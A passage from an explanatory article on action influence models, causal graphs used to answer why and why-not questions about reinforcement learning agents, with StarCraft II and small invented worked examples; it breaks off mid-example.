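# Action influence models and distal explanations of reinforcement learning agents

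## Reinforcement learning, causal models and questions about why an agent acted

An action influence model is a causal model of the environment in which an artificial agent acts. It is a graph whose nodes are quantities in the environment and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each arrow is labelled with the action that activates it. Researchers use these graphs to answer "why did the agent do A?" and "why didn't it do B?". Madumal, Miller and colleagues introduced the method for reinforcement learning agents in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019). A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), extended it to later actions that the present one makes possible. The method takes its formal tools from the mathematics of causation and its idea of a good answer from philosophy and psychology.

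### What a trained agent stores

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in a *state* (a description of the current situation), picks an *action*, and receives a new state and a number called the *reward*. Madumal and colleagues use the running example of an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game about building a base and an army. The agent's state has nine variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks. Its four actions include building a supply depot and building a barracks.

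The usual formalism is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, $R$ gives the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that maps states to actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward. Many algorithms search for it by way of the *action value*:

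$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t+1} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

This is the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Once the agent has good estimates, it can simply choose the action with the highest estimated value.

The trouble for explanation comes from how the agent arrives at these numbers. Q-learning, a common algorithm, applies this update after each step, with $\alpha$ as the learning rate and $s'$ as the new state:

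$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

The update uses the new state $s'$ only through its value. Afterward, the agent has a slightly better estimate for the pair $(s,a)$ but no record that $a$ led to $s'$. Such algorithms are *model-free*, meaning they never estimate $T$, the part of the formalism that describes what actions do. A *model-based* agent does estimate $T$ and can plan by looking ahead through predicted states, which a programmer could print out. If someone asks why a model-free agent built a depot, a programmer can read out only that the depot scored, say, 0.8 and the barracks 0.7.

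Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) formalised this complaint in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* In their example, an agent starts in $s_0$, where the first action leads to $s_1$ and the second to $s_2$, with no reward for either. In $s_1$, the first action gives a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1; in $s_2$, these rewards are swapped. Without discounting, both actions in $s_0$ have the value 2, so nobody can tell from the value of the starting state which route the agent expects to follow. The paper proves that when several optimal policies exist, no after-the-fact method can recover the expected future from the values.

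The proof depends on ties and on having access only to the values. With a simulator, one could run the agent forward, but the futures this produces can differ from those behind the agent's action values. Yau and colleagues found such a difference in a blackjack player trained on a small, fixed set of past experience. It overestimated the chance of going bust and so stopped taking cards too early. Their remedy is to keep a second table during training, with a running discounted count of the states that contributed to each value. In the tabular case, if both tables start at zero, multiplying these counts by the rewards gives the action values exactly, but this guarantee does not hold for deep networks.

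A model-free agent has no explicit account of the consequences of its actions, but its network may learn an implicit one. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a model-free agent called DRC forms internal plans that predict the long-term effects of its moves, according to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The evidence is fairly strong, since intervening on the plans inside the network changed the agent's behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalise across a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result. An agent trained on one fixed reward, like the StarCraft player, may not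 meet the condition about diverse goals. Even where an implicit model exists, extracting it takes specially designed probes or queries. Madumal and colleagues instead used a separate causal model alongside the agent.

### Structural causal models

Action influence models build on a kind of causal model that goes back to Halpern and Pearl, in Part I of *Causes and Explanations*. Its variables are either *exogenous* (external) or *endogenous* (internal). Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model and represent background conditions. Endogenous variables get theirs from other variables, and each has a *structural equation* that determines its value. Formally, a model is a pair $M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{F})$, where $\mathcal{S}$ lists the variables and their possible values and $\mathcal{F}$ contains one equation $F_X$ for each endogenous variable $X$. The causal graph has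 an arrow from $Y$ to $X$ whenever $F_X$ depends on $Y$, and in nearly all of this work it has no loops.

A broken television, which Halpern and Pearl, in Part II of *Causes and Explanations*, use for another purpose, makes a convenient model with two internal variables. $T$ is 1 if the picture tube works and $P$ is 1 if there is a picture. $U_0$ is whatever determines the state of the tube, and $U_1$ is 1 if some other, unknown fault is present:

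$$T = U_0, \qquad P = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } U_1 = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } U_1 = 1 \end{cases}$$

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and overrides its equation. If a technician fits a working tube, we replace $T = U_0$ with $T = 1$ and leave the equation for $P$ unchanged. The picture then comes back, provided there is no other fault. Intervening on $P$ does not change $T$, just as projecting an image onto the dead screen does not mend the tube. The equals sign therefore works only from right to left, like an assignment in a computer program.

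A *counterfactual* is a question about a particular occasion. Suppose that last night the tube was dead and nothing else was wrong, so $U_0 = 0$ and $U_1 = 0$. To find out whether there would have been a picture if the tube had worked, we keep the external variables at last night's values, set $T$ to 1, and solve the equations again. This gives $P = 1$, which Halpern and Pearl write as $(M, \vec{u}) \models [T \leftarrow 1](P = 1)$, where $\vec{u}$ is the values of the external variables. If the unknown fault had also been present, the same calculation would have given $P = 0$, and the dead tube would not have caused the blank screen.

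Halpern and Pearl show that it is too simple to define a cause as anything without which the effect would not have happened. Suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match would have been enough to burn it. If only one match were removed, the forest would still burn, so by the simple definition neither arsonist caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl's definition allows the test to run under a contingency. If the second match is held unlit, the fire does depend on the first. Further conditions rule out contingencies that would interfere with the causal process itself, and exclude irrelevant details from the cause, such as the fact that the arsonist also sneezed.

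Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as a fact that the person asking does not yet know and that, if true, would be a cause of the thing to be explained. If a man developed lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing, someone who already knows about his job needs to be told how asbestos fibres lead to cancer, whereas someone who knows about the fibres needs to be told about his job. Madumal and colleagues set this part of the theory aside and assume no knowledge of what the questioner already knows.

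Action influence models inherit the dependence of Halpern and Pearl's theory on whoever builds the model. If no internal variable stands for oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause of any fire. Conversely, adding a variable can create an explanation. In the television example, when the tube works and an unknown fault, represented by $U_1$, blanks the screen, the model offers no explanation, but adding an internal variable that copies $U_1$ provides one. Halpern and Pearl compare this to introducing gods to explain otherwise inexplicable events. They regard the dependence as a feature because it moves the argument to which model represents the world better. It is also a reason for caution when relying on a generated explanation, which can mention only things that a modeller thought to include.

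### Facts and foils

A correct list of causes can still miss what the questioner wanted to know. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Perhaps its most important finding is that people rarely ask just "why P?" but instead ask "why P rather than Q?", often leaving Q unsaid. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the *fact* and Q the *foil*.

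His example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. A foil is an alternative to the outcome, whereas the counterfactual in the last section was an alternative to a cause (what if the tube had worked?), though writers often use one word for both.

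Why should people ask in this way? Mostly because something surprised them, and the foil is what they had expected. That makes it useful to whoever has to answer, as it points to the part of the story the questioner doesn't understand. It also makes the answer shorter. On Lipton's account one need only cite a difference between the history of the fact and that of the foil. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates this with a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their features:

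| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A full explanation of why a program labelled a picture a bee cites every feature. Explaining why it chose bee rather than fly takes only the stinger and the wings, so the legs and eyes can be left out. Miller uses structural models to define a contrastive cause as a pair, here ⟨4 wings, 2 wings⟩. The first half is part of the cause of the fact (bee), and the second would be part of the cause of the foil (fly) in some situation that the model allows. The two halves cannot share any values, and the pair must cover all the differences. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) proposes changes to the formal conditions. Miller also covers questions of the form "why P this time but Q last time?", where both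 events happened.

Not everyone accepts that the foil matters. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied, and Miller agrees, that a person can answer the first question while knowing far less than the second requires. For example, someone who can see only an insect's wings can still say why it is a bee rather than a fly. This reply seems right. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber's objection is harder to dismiss. They argue that some why-questions come from curiosity and have no hidden foil, and that people who ask them want the unbroken causal chain. It is therefore safer to say that why-questions usually have a foil.

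In practice, it is hard to know which foil a questioner has in mind. Reading a bare "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help, because Lipton argued that answering that question requires giving all the causes of P. Madumal and colleagues avoid guessing by having the questioner name the other action. They could also draw on a 2009 study by Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami, which found that "why" and "why not" were the explanatory questions users most wanted answered.

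### From the action to the reward

Madumal and colleagues propose explaining an action by the chain of effects that leads from it to reward. For example, building a supply depot raises the number of depots, which allows the agent to have more units and so destroy more enemy units and buildings, its goal. More depots lead to more units only if the agent also trains units, a dependence that the 2020 follow-up addresses. Building a barracks has its own chain, which merges with the depot's chain at the number of units, so the two differ only at the start. If someone asks why the agent didn't build a barracks, the generated answer is therefore that it wanted more supply depots to destroy more units and buildings.

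Action influence models explain an action by following the causal chain forward to its effects, whereas Halpern and Pearl explain an event by its causes. An explanation of the agent's action in their sense would cite whatever produced the choice. Miller reports Daniel Dennett's distinction between "why" meaning "how come?", which asks for a process, and "why" meaning "what for?", which asks for a reason. Action influence models answer "what for?". People seem to like such answers. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations appeal to intentions.

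Miller distinguishes explaining how a system reached a decision from justifying the decision. A justification shows that the decision was a good one and need not describe how the system made it. The structural equations describe the game rather than the network that picked the depot, so an explanation could in principle give a true chain of effects for a choice that the agent made for other reasons.

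Earlier work had also tried to explain the choices of agents in Markov decision processes. For instance, Omar Zia Khan, Pascal Poupart and James Black filled in templates of the form "action A is likely to increase variable P". Madumal and colleagues object that none of these methods uses a causal model, which they think is necessary for answering "why not" questions. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

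A complete model of the environment would supply that information, but learning one is hard, which is often why people use a model-free agent. As a compromise, they have a person draw the causal graph and a regression program fit the equations to the agent's own experience during training. They argue that rough equations are enough, because the equations only have to explain particular choices and are not used for planning. They add that the direction of cause and effect is much easier to write down by hand than the full dynamics, and that it can be tested against data. Still, they list the need for a ready-made graph as a weakness, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also names it as the method's shortcoming.

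## Building an action influence model by hand

A designer has to choose the variables, draw the arrows between them and label each arrow with an action before a regression program can fit the equations.

### The formal definition

To the external variables $\mathcal{U}$, the internal variables $\mathcal{V}$ and their possible values $\mathcal{R}$, Madumal and colleagues add the agent's set of actions $\mathcal{A}$. Together these form the model's *signature*:

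$$\mathcal{S}_a = (\mathcal{U}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{A})$$

An action influence model is the pair $(\mathcal{S}_a, \mathcal{F})$. For each internal variable $X$, $\mathcal{F}$ contains a separate equation $F_{X.A}$ for each action $A$ that influences $X$, rather than a single equation for $X$. The arrows into $X$ that belong to $F_{X.A}$ are labeled $A$. The *reward variables* are the variables with no outgoing arrows.

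In the StarCraft II model, for example, the number of the agent's own units, $A_n$, depends on the numbers of supply depots $S$ and barracks $B$, but only when the agent trains a unit (the action $A_m$). The equation for this, $F_{A_n.A_m}(S,B)$, does not apply when the agent attacks or builds.

The definition does not specify what happens to a variable under an action that has no equation for it, though the natural reading is that the variable keeps its value. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, restate the definition to require an equation for every combination of action and variable, or $|\mathcal{A}| \times |\mathcal{V}|$ in all. Under their version, an action influence model is a collection of ordinary causal models, one for each action.

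### Labels instead of an action variable

Yu and colleagues compare two designs, one with a separate graph for each action and one with a single graph that includes the action as a variable. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a toy world with two squares. The state consists of the robot's position and whether each square is clean, and the actions are Left, Right and Suck. With separate graphs, the next condition of square 1 depends only on its present condition under Left, but also on the robot's position under Suck. In the single graph, the next condition of square 1 depends on its present condition, the robot's position and the action. This graph is correct, but its arrows don't show that the position matters only when the robot sucks.

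If the number of actions is finite, both designs can make exactly the same predictions, because a function $f(\mathbf{x}, a)$ is equivalent to a list of functions $f_a(\mathbf{x})$, one for each action. The labels let someone read the graph one action at a time, as they need to when answering a question about a particular action.

They also have a cost. Each equation learns only from the steps on which the agent took its action, even when several actions have almost the same effect on a variable. Yu and colleagues point out that this wastes data and duplicates parameters, and that it cannot work at all when there are infinitely many actions, as with the throttle of an engine. (Their own method learns a single model with action variables and splits it by action afterwards.)

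Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) raise a different objection in *CausalXRL*, that people learn little from some arrows that they couldn't learn by watching the game. In a strategy game with many units, each type of unit has fixed abilities, so an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base will be there whenever those units attack it. The objection seems right about the arrow but less so about its equation, since a spectator can't easily see how much difference ten more units would make.

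An action influence model treats actions as labels rather than variables, so it cannot represent what causes them. For example, it can represent the effects of building a depot, but not what led the agent to build one. This is the formal reason why its answers justify an action without describing how the agent chose it, a limitation that *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges. By contrast, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the action as a variable with its own mechanism. *CausalPlan* (2025), a method for guiding teams of agents based on language models, goes further and draws arrows into the next action from the current state and the previous action.

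### Choosing the variables

The designer starts by choosing variables that a person would recognise in an answer. *Distal Explanations* illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. The state has six yes-or-no variables: the robot's location, whether it is wet, whether it has an umbrella, whether it is raining, whether it has coffee, and whether the user has coffee. The robot can go, buy coffee, get an umbrella or deliver coffee. These actions can influence every variable except the rain, so the rain is external and the other five are internal.

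In the example's only equation, "user has coffee" depends on "robot has coffee" and on the robot's location. The paper gives the equation as $F_{Usr} = C + L$, but the plus sign must mean "and", because the user gets coffee only if the robot has some and is in the right place. In an ordinary linear regression, the plus sign would mean addition, and each condition would contribute half of the value that represents a delivery.

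The coffee robot's variables are already defined, but a computer game usually has far too many to include in a model. For a StarCraft II mini-game about producing marines, the basic infantry unit, Yu and colleagues kept six of the hundreds of variables in the game's interface: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the amount of money, and the time. They also reduced the actions to a choice of what to build next, and used simple rules for details such as where to put a building. Zhang and colleagues worked with MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research, whose state is a 16 × 16 grid with 27 features per cell, or 6,912 numbers. They replaced these with counts that experts had suggested, such as the number of enemy barracks.

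Both of these methods learn their arrows from data, but people still have to choose the variables. Zhang and colleagues say that even programs that discover concepts automatically need a lot of human help to group and prune the results.

A short list of variables keeps the answers short but limits what they can explain. If an agent wins because it places its army well, an explanation based only on unit counts will wrongly give the number of units as the reason. If simple rules decide where the barracks go, the model has no action for choosing their location, so it can't be used to answer questions about that choice.

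### Drawing and labelling the arrows

For each action, the designer then goes through every ordered pair of variables and decides whether the first directly affects the second when the agent takes that action. With nine variables and four actions, as in StarCraft II, this comes to $9 \times 8 \times 4 = 288$ yes-or-no questions. Drawing the graph is feasible because most of them have an obvious answer. But the number of questions grows quickly with the number of variables. The largest benchmark that Madumal and colleagues used, a simulated two-legged walker, has 14 state variables and four actions, which makes 728 questions.

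Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls arrows non-committal because an arrow from $Y$ to $X$ allows the equation for $X$ to use $Y$, but the fitted equation may ignore it. Without the arrow, the equation cannot use $Y$, whatever the data look like. A designer who cares only about prediction should draw an arrow when in doubt. This advice is less good for explanation, because a program that searches the graph for causal chains will follow every arrow, including the useless ones.

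The graph must also have no loops, which can be awkward because real environments have many. In StarCraft II, for example, workers gather the minerals needed to produce more workers. A designer must either make separate copies of the variables for now and for later, or drop one of the two arrows between workers and minerals.

The designer doesn't have to mark the reward variables, because the definition identifies them as the variables at the end of a chain. This can have odd results. If a designer adds "robot is wet" to the coffee graph and draws no arrow out of it, wetness becomes a reward variable. The definition also doesn't record whether more of a reward variable is good or bad. An answer like "in order to have more destroyed units" makes sense only because the designer chose reward variables for which more is better. Yu and colleagues are more explicit about this, since they have the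 user write the reward as a sum of terms, each a function of what happened on that step. In the marine game, the only term is worth 1 for each new marine.

### The StarCraft II graph

The graph that Madumal and colleagues drew has nine variables: workers ($W$), supply depots ($S$), barracks ($B$), enemy location ($E_l$), the number, health and location of the agent's own units ($A_n$, $A_h$, $A_l$), destroyed units ($D_u$) and destroyed buildings ($D_b$). It has twelve arrows:

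| Action | Arrows | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot ($A_s$) | $W \to S$ | 1 |
| Build barracks ($A_b$) | $W \to B$ | 1 |
| Train offensive unit ($A_m$) | $S \to A_n$, $B \to A_n$ | 2 |
| Attack ($A_a$) | from $A_n$, $A_h$, $A_l$ and $E_l$ to both $D_u$ and $D_b$ | 8 |

The paper's text confirms the attack arrows from $A_n$. The other six arrows are inferred from the number of labels, since an arrow from each of the three remaining variables to each of the two rewards makes six.

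On this reading, all the arrows into each variable carry the same label, so the model needs five equations, for $S$, $B$, $A_n$, $D_u$ and $D_b$. The stricter definition by Yu and colleagues would require 36. Omitting the other 31 amounts to assuming that nothing changes in those cases, and at least one of these assumptions is false. The attacker loses units when it attacks, but no arrow labelled "attack" leads into $A_n$, so the model's answers cannot include these losses.

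Comparing the graph with the game's rules turns up further gaps. Yu and colleagues list four rules that matter for producing marines:

- Building a barracks requires at least one supply depot.
- Marines come from barracks.
- The number of supply depots limits the number of marines.
- Building anything requires enough money.

The graph covers the second and third rules with its arrows into $A_n$, but it has no arrow from depots to barracks and no variable for money. These omissions keep the graph simple and the answers short. However, if the agent builds its first depot because a barracks requires one, the graph can't provide that reason. It can only explain the depot through the chain from depots to units to destroyed enemies, which is true of depots in general.

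### Recording experience and fitting the equations

While the agent trains, the program saves each step as a tuple $e_t = (s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ of the state, action, reward and next state. It then updates the equations using random batches of saved steps. Each step updates only the equations for the action the agent took. For example, a step on which the agent built a depot updates only $F_{S.A_s}(W)$.

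Madumal and colleagues allow any regression method. With the usual squared error, the fitted equation is

$$\hat{F}_{X.A} = \arg\min_{F} \sum_{t \,:\, a_t = A} \left( x_{t+1} - F(\mathbf{p}_t) \right)^2$$

where $\mathbf{p}_t$ contains the values at step $t$ of the variables whose arrows into $X$ carry the label $A$. The sum runs only over the steps with action $A$.

They tried three methods. *Linear regression* multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights are easy to read, but it cannot represent a threshold or a cap. A *decision tree* divides the data into ranges and predicts the average within each one. This suits thresholds, such as needing a barracks to produce any marines, but a tree cannot predict a value outside the range of its data, which is a drawback for questions about things that have not happened. A *neural network* can fit curves and interactions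 between inputs, but is harder to inspect.

The network was also the slowest to fit, though not by enough to matter. For StarCraft II, it took 3.33 seconds, compared with 0.144 for linear regression and 0.025 for a tree. Madumal and colleagues found that the network was rarely worth using and that linear regression was adequate in most cases. They describe linearity as a strong assumption, which they could make for StarCraft II because it has relatively few variables.

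Uneven data is a more serious problem. A well-trained agent takes some actions often and others hardly ever, and each equation gets data only from its own action. The question "Why not B?" is about an action the agent did not take, and perhaps seldom takes in similar situations, so the answer may rest on the equations with the least data. Fitting the equations during training helps, since agents usually explore more at the start, but that early data comes from the situations an untrained agent reaches, which may differ from those a trained agent faces.

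### Time and a variable's own earlier value

The equations use the values at one step to predict a variable at the next, but each variable appears only once in the graph, without a time index. This is a problem for variables that accumulate. Building a depot adds one to the existing depots, so the current number of depots is the most useful input for predicting the next number. Yet the only input to the equation $F_{S.A_s}(W)$ is the number of workers. Including the current number of depots would require an arrow from $S$ to itself, which would be a loop.

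The number of workers alone can predict the number of depots if the two tend to grow together. Suppose an agent usually builds its first depot when it has 6 workers, its second at 12 and its third at 18. The regression will give $S = W/6$, which fits perfectly. If an enemy raid then kills 12 of the 18 workers, the equation predicts a total of one depot, even though the next one will be the fourth.

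The equation $S = W/6$ describes the agent's habits more than it describes the game, so it will be out of date if further training changes the order in which the agent builds things. Yu and colleagues prove that, by contrast, each variable's complete set of direct causes is the same whatever policy collected the data, provided that the variables' next values arise independently given the present state and action, and that no dependence cancels out by coincidence.

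Their own model has two copies of each variable, one for the current step and one for the next, and every arrow runs from a current variable to a next-step variable. An arrow from the current number of depots to the next number therefore doesn't create a loop. The drawback is that most counts don't change from one step to the next, so an equation that repeats the old value will usually be right, and high accuracy reveals little about the other arrows.

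Zhang and colleagues instead predict the change in each variable, $\Delta x_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$, so an effect such as "adds one" becomes a constant that any regression can find. They also discard steps on which none of their variables changed. This saves space but may discard evidence, since an attempt to build something can fail for lack of money and leave every count unchanged.

The designer also has to choose the length of a step. A building in StarCraft II takes time to finish. If a step is shorter than that, the count will not yet have risen when the program records the next state, and the regression would show no effect from ordering a depot.

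### A smaller game

An invented game with five variables makes the calculations easier. Workers ($W$) build depots ($S$) and barracks ($B$), which together determine the number of marines ($N$). Marines destroy enemy units ($D$), the only reward variable.

| Action | Arrows | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Build depot | $W \to S$ | $S$ rises by 1 |
| Build barracks | $W \to B$ | $B$ rises by 1 |
| Train | $S \to N$, $B \to N$ | $N = 3S + 2B$ |
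| Attack | $N \to D$ | $D = 0.5N$ |

The current state is $S = 1$ and $B = 2$, and there are enough workers to build. If the agent trains, it will have $N = 3 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 7$ marines, and if it then attacks, it will destroy $D = 0.5 \times 7 = 3.5$ enemy units. The result can be a fraction because a regression predicts averages. With one more depot, the same calculation gives 10 marines and 5 destroyed units.

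Each build equation uses its variable's earlier value to avoid the problem with workers and depots. The other two equations give totals, where $N$ is the size of the army after training and $D$ is the number of units this army destroys in an attack. A depot affects $D$ only if the agent later trains and then attacks, and the equations include no check that it will.

The equation for marines shares a fault with any linear equation for StarCraft II. With four depots and no barracks, it gives 12 marines, even though marines come from barracks. Depots set an upper limit on the number of marines, so the equation should take a minimum instead of a sum. The linear version can still be a fair approximation near the states in the data, where the agent has some depots and some barracks.

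### Missing variables and wrong arrows

Before fitting the equations, a designer must know which variables matter, which way each arrow points, which action activates it, what the agent's goal is, and roughly what form the equations take. Madumal and colleagues had this knowledge for StarCraft II and five standard benchmarks, and drew all the graphs themselves. *Distal Explanations* says that such graphs are easy to verify with data, but this may become infeasible in larger domains. In *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Madumal (2020) acknowledges that the causal structure can't always be given beforehand, especially in fully autonomous domains.

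Some mistakes do show up in the data. Suppose barracks in the small game cost money, but the designer has left money out of the model. The action "build barracks" will sometimes add one and sometimes add nothing. If the agent can afford the barracks 60% of the time, the regression will predict a rise of 0.6, which never happens. The errors will all be either +0.4 or −0.6, instead of scattering around zero. This pattern suggests a missing variable. If the raw game state includes the amount of money, plotting the errors against it will show that money is the missing variable.

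A missing arrow also makes predictions worse. If the designer forgets the arrow from barracks to marines, the equation has to predict $N$ from depots alone, and it will be wrong whenever the number of barracks varies independently. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that if the equations are well trained, adding inputs never makes the predictions worse on average. Checking accuracy therefore doesn't help the designer find arrows that should not be there. For example, an unnecessary arrow from workers to marines would not make the predictions worse, at least with plenty of data.

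An unnecessary arrow could harm the explanations. Workers and marines both increase as a game goes on, so they are correlated even if neither affects the other. When Yu and colleagues kept every possible arrow in their marine game and relied on the network's learned weights to pick out the important ones, they got chains in which the number of supply depots naturally grows with time. To avoid this, the designer can test whether a variable still helps to predict the effect once the action and the current values of all the other variables are known. In the small game, workers would not help to predict marines once the program had the numbers of depots and barracks, so the designer could delete the arrow from workers to marines. Leaving it in with a weight close to zero is not enough, because the search for causal chains ignores the weights.

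Reversed arrows are harder to catch by checking the fit. A linear regression with one input explains the same share of variation in both directions, so depots predict marines exactly as well as marines predict depots. The order of events helps show which way the arrow runs. If it ran from marines to depots under the action "train", the number of depots would rise after the agent trained, but the records would show marines increasing and depots staying the same. A designer who can control the agent can run a stronger test by making it build a depot when it otherwise would not have, having it train, and checking whether it ends up with more marines.

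All of these checks depend on the agent having tried the relevant actions. Yu and colleagues found no arrow from workers to money in their marine game, although every human player knows that more workers bring in more money. They attribute this to the agent not having explored building more workers enough for the relationship to show. A person drawing the graph by hand would have included that arrow, which is an advantage of the method, but the regression would still have had very little data to estimate how much money another worker brings in.

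## Answering why and why-not questions

Once the designer has drawn the graph and the regression program has fitted the equations, a program can answer questions about the agent by searching the graph, looking up values and filling in a sentence. It handles questions of the form "why A?", where A is the action the agent took, and "why not B?", where B is the foil.

### Complete and minimally complete explanations

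To answer "why A?", the program starts from the arrows labelled with action A. The variables they point to are the *head variables*, which the action affects first. It then follows the arrows forward from each head variable until it reaches the reward variables. Only the first arrow has to be labelled A. In the StarCraft II graph, the chain for building a supply depot runs from depots ($S$) to the agent's own units ($A_n$) along an arrow labelled "train". It then runs to destroyed units ($D_u$) and destroyed buildings ($D_b$) along arrows labelled "attack".

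Madumal and colleagues define the *complete explanation* of A as three groups of variables and their values:

$$\left(\vec{X}_h = \vec{x}_h,\ \ \vec{X}_i = \vec{x}_i,\ \ \vec{X}_r = \vec{x}_r\right)$$

Here $\vec{X}_h$ contains the head variables, $\vec{X}_r$ the reward variables at the end of the chain, and $\vec{X}_i$ the variables in between. The values come from the current state. The *minimally complete explanation* replaces $\vec{X}_i$ with $\vec{X}_p$, which contains only the variables immediately before a reward variable. For example, the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3 \to V_4 \to R$ reduces to $V_1$, $V_4$ and $R$.

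Madumal and colleagues justify this choice on psychological grounds, citing a 1997 study by John McClure and Denis Hilton for the view that the goal matters most in explaining an action. The reward variables represent the agent's goals, but a reward alone is just a number, so they also keep the variables just before it, which describe the goal in terms a person can understand. Together these variables give only a long-term motive, so they keep the head variables as the immediate reason. They omit the other variables because a long chain could overwhelm the listener. They call this a simple definition and allow that other rules are possible, such as one based on what the listener already knows.

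In the StarCraft II graph, the rule never removes anything because the chains are short. Depots and barracks each point directly to the number of units, which points directly to the rewards, and the chains for training and attacking are even shorter.

The definition has a gap for the attack action, whose head variables, $D_u$ and $D_b$, are also the rewards, so the chain contains nothing before them. Madumal and colleagues also describe the minimal explanation informally, as the first and last arrows of the chain together with the variables at both ends. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats this description. Under the informal description, the answer to "why attack?" would include the army's size, health and location, which a listener would probably want to know. But the answer to "why a depot?" would then also include the number of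 workers, which the formal definition leaves out.

### Comparing the fact with the foil

To answer "why not B?", the program goes through four steps:

1. It finds the minimally complete explanation of the actual action A, with values from the current state.
2. It finds the minimally complete explanation of B, with values from a *counterfactual instantiation*. Variables that come before B's arrows keep their current values. The structural equations then compute the variables that come after, one by one along the chain.
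3. It compares the two explanations and keeps only what differs.
4. It puts the differences into a sentence template, along with the reward variables of A.

The third step applies Lipton's idea of citing only a difference. In Miller's formal version, this means that the two sets of values have an empty intersection. Madumal and colleagues' published definition requires a non-empty intersection ($\neq \emptyset$), but this is surely a misprint, because they then say that the explanation covers only differences.

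Their worked example is harder to reconcile with the definitions. An agent builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build a barracks. These are the values they give:

| | Workers | Depots | Barracks | Own units | Destroyed units | Destroyed buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 12 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Counterfactual | 12 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

The program compares one depot with three. It answers that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

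Under the definition, simulating a barracks should leave the number of depots at 1, because depots are not on the chain from barracks to reward. Only the numbers for barracks, units and the two rewards could change, but in the table only the number of depots does. Madumal and colleagues say the example needs the "optimal/maximum value" of $S$, so the 3 is probably what the depot equation predicts for 12 workers. If so, the program compared the current number of depots with the number the agent usually has at that stage, and the answer did not depend on the barracks. The rewards are the same in both rows, so these numbers give no reason to call the depot more desirable.

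The first version of the paper used a different example, in which the agent trains marines and someone again asks why it didn't build a barracks. Madumal and colleagues begin their answer by noting that the agent has two barracks, which is the optimal number, so the questioner at least learns something about the action they asked about.

### A depot or a barracks?

The smaller game from the previous section lets us check every number. The agent has one depot and two barracks. After training, its army has $N = 3S + 2B$ marines, and an attack destroys $D = 0.5N$ enemy units. Suppose the agent has just trained and attacked, and now builds a depot.

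| | Depots ($S$) | Barracks ($B$) | Marines ($N$) | Destroyed units ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| After building a depot | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| After building a barracks | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |

Taken literally, the published definitions give the wrong answer here. The depot's values come from the current state, before the depot exists, but the barracks' values come from a simulation in which the barracks already exists. The depot therefore gets 7 marines and 3.5 destroyed units, while the barracks gets 9 and 4.5, so the barracks looks better. Any foil that improves on the current state would look better than the agent's choice for the same reason.

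The obvious fix is to simulate both actions, and Yu and colleagues do roughly this in their version of the definitions. They replace the actual action with the foil and run their learned model forward for a fixed number of steps, with the agent's policy choosing the later actions. For the actual action, they either run the same simulation or use the real future if it has already been recorded. Using the recorded future can bring back a milder form of the problem, because real outcomes include luck and simulated ones include the model's errors. Their comparison rule is also clearer: it keeps the variables in each explanation that are missing from the other or have a different value there.

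With both actions simulated, the minimally complete explanation of the depot is $S = 2$, $N = 10$, $D = 5$. Depots are the head variable, marines come just before the reward, and destroyed units are the reward. The answer to "why a depot?" is then:

> Because this gives the agent more supply depots (2), which leads to more marines (10), as the goal is to destroy more enemy units (5).

The explanation of the barracks is $B = 3$, $N = 9$, $D = 4.5$. It has no value in common with the explanation of the depot, so the comparison keeps everything. The answer to "why not a barracks?" is:

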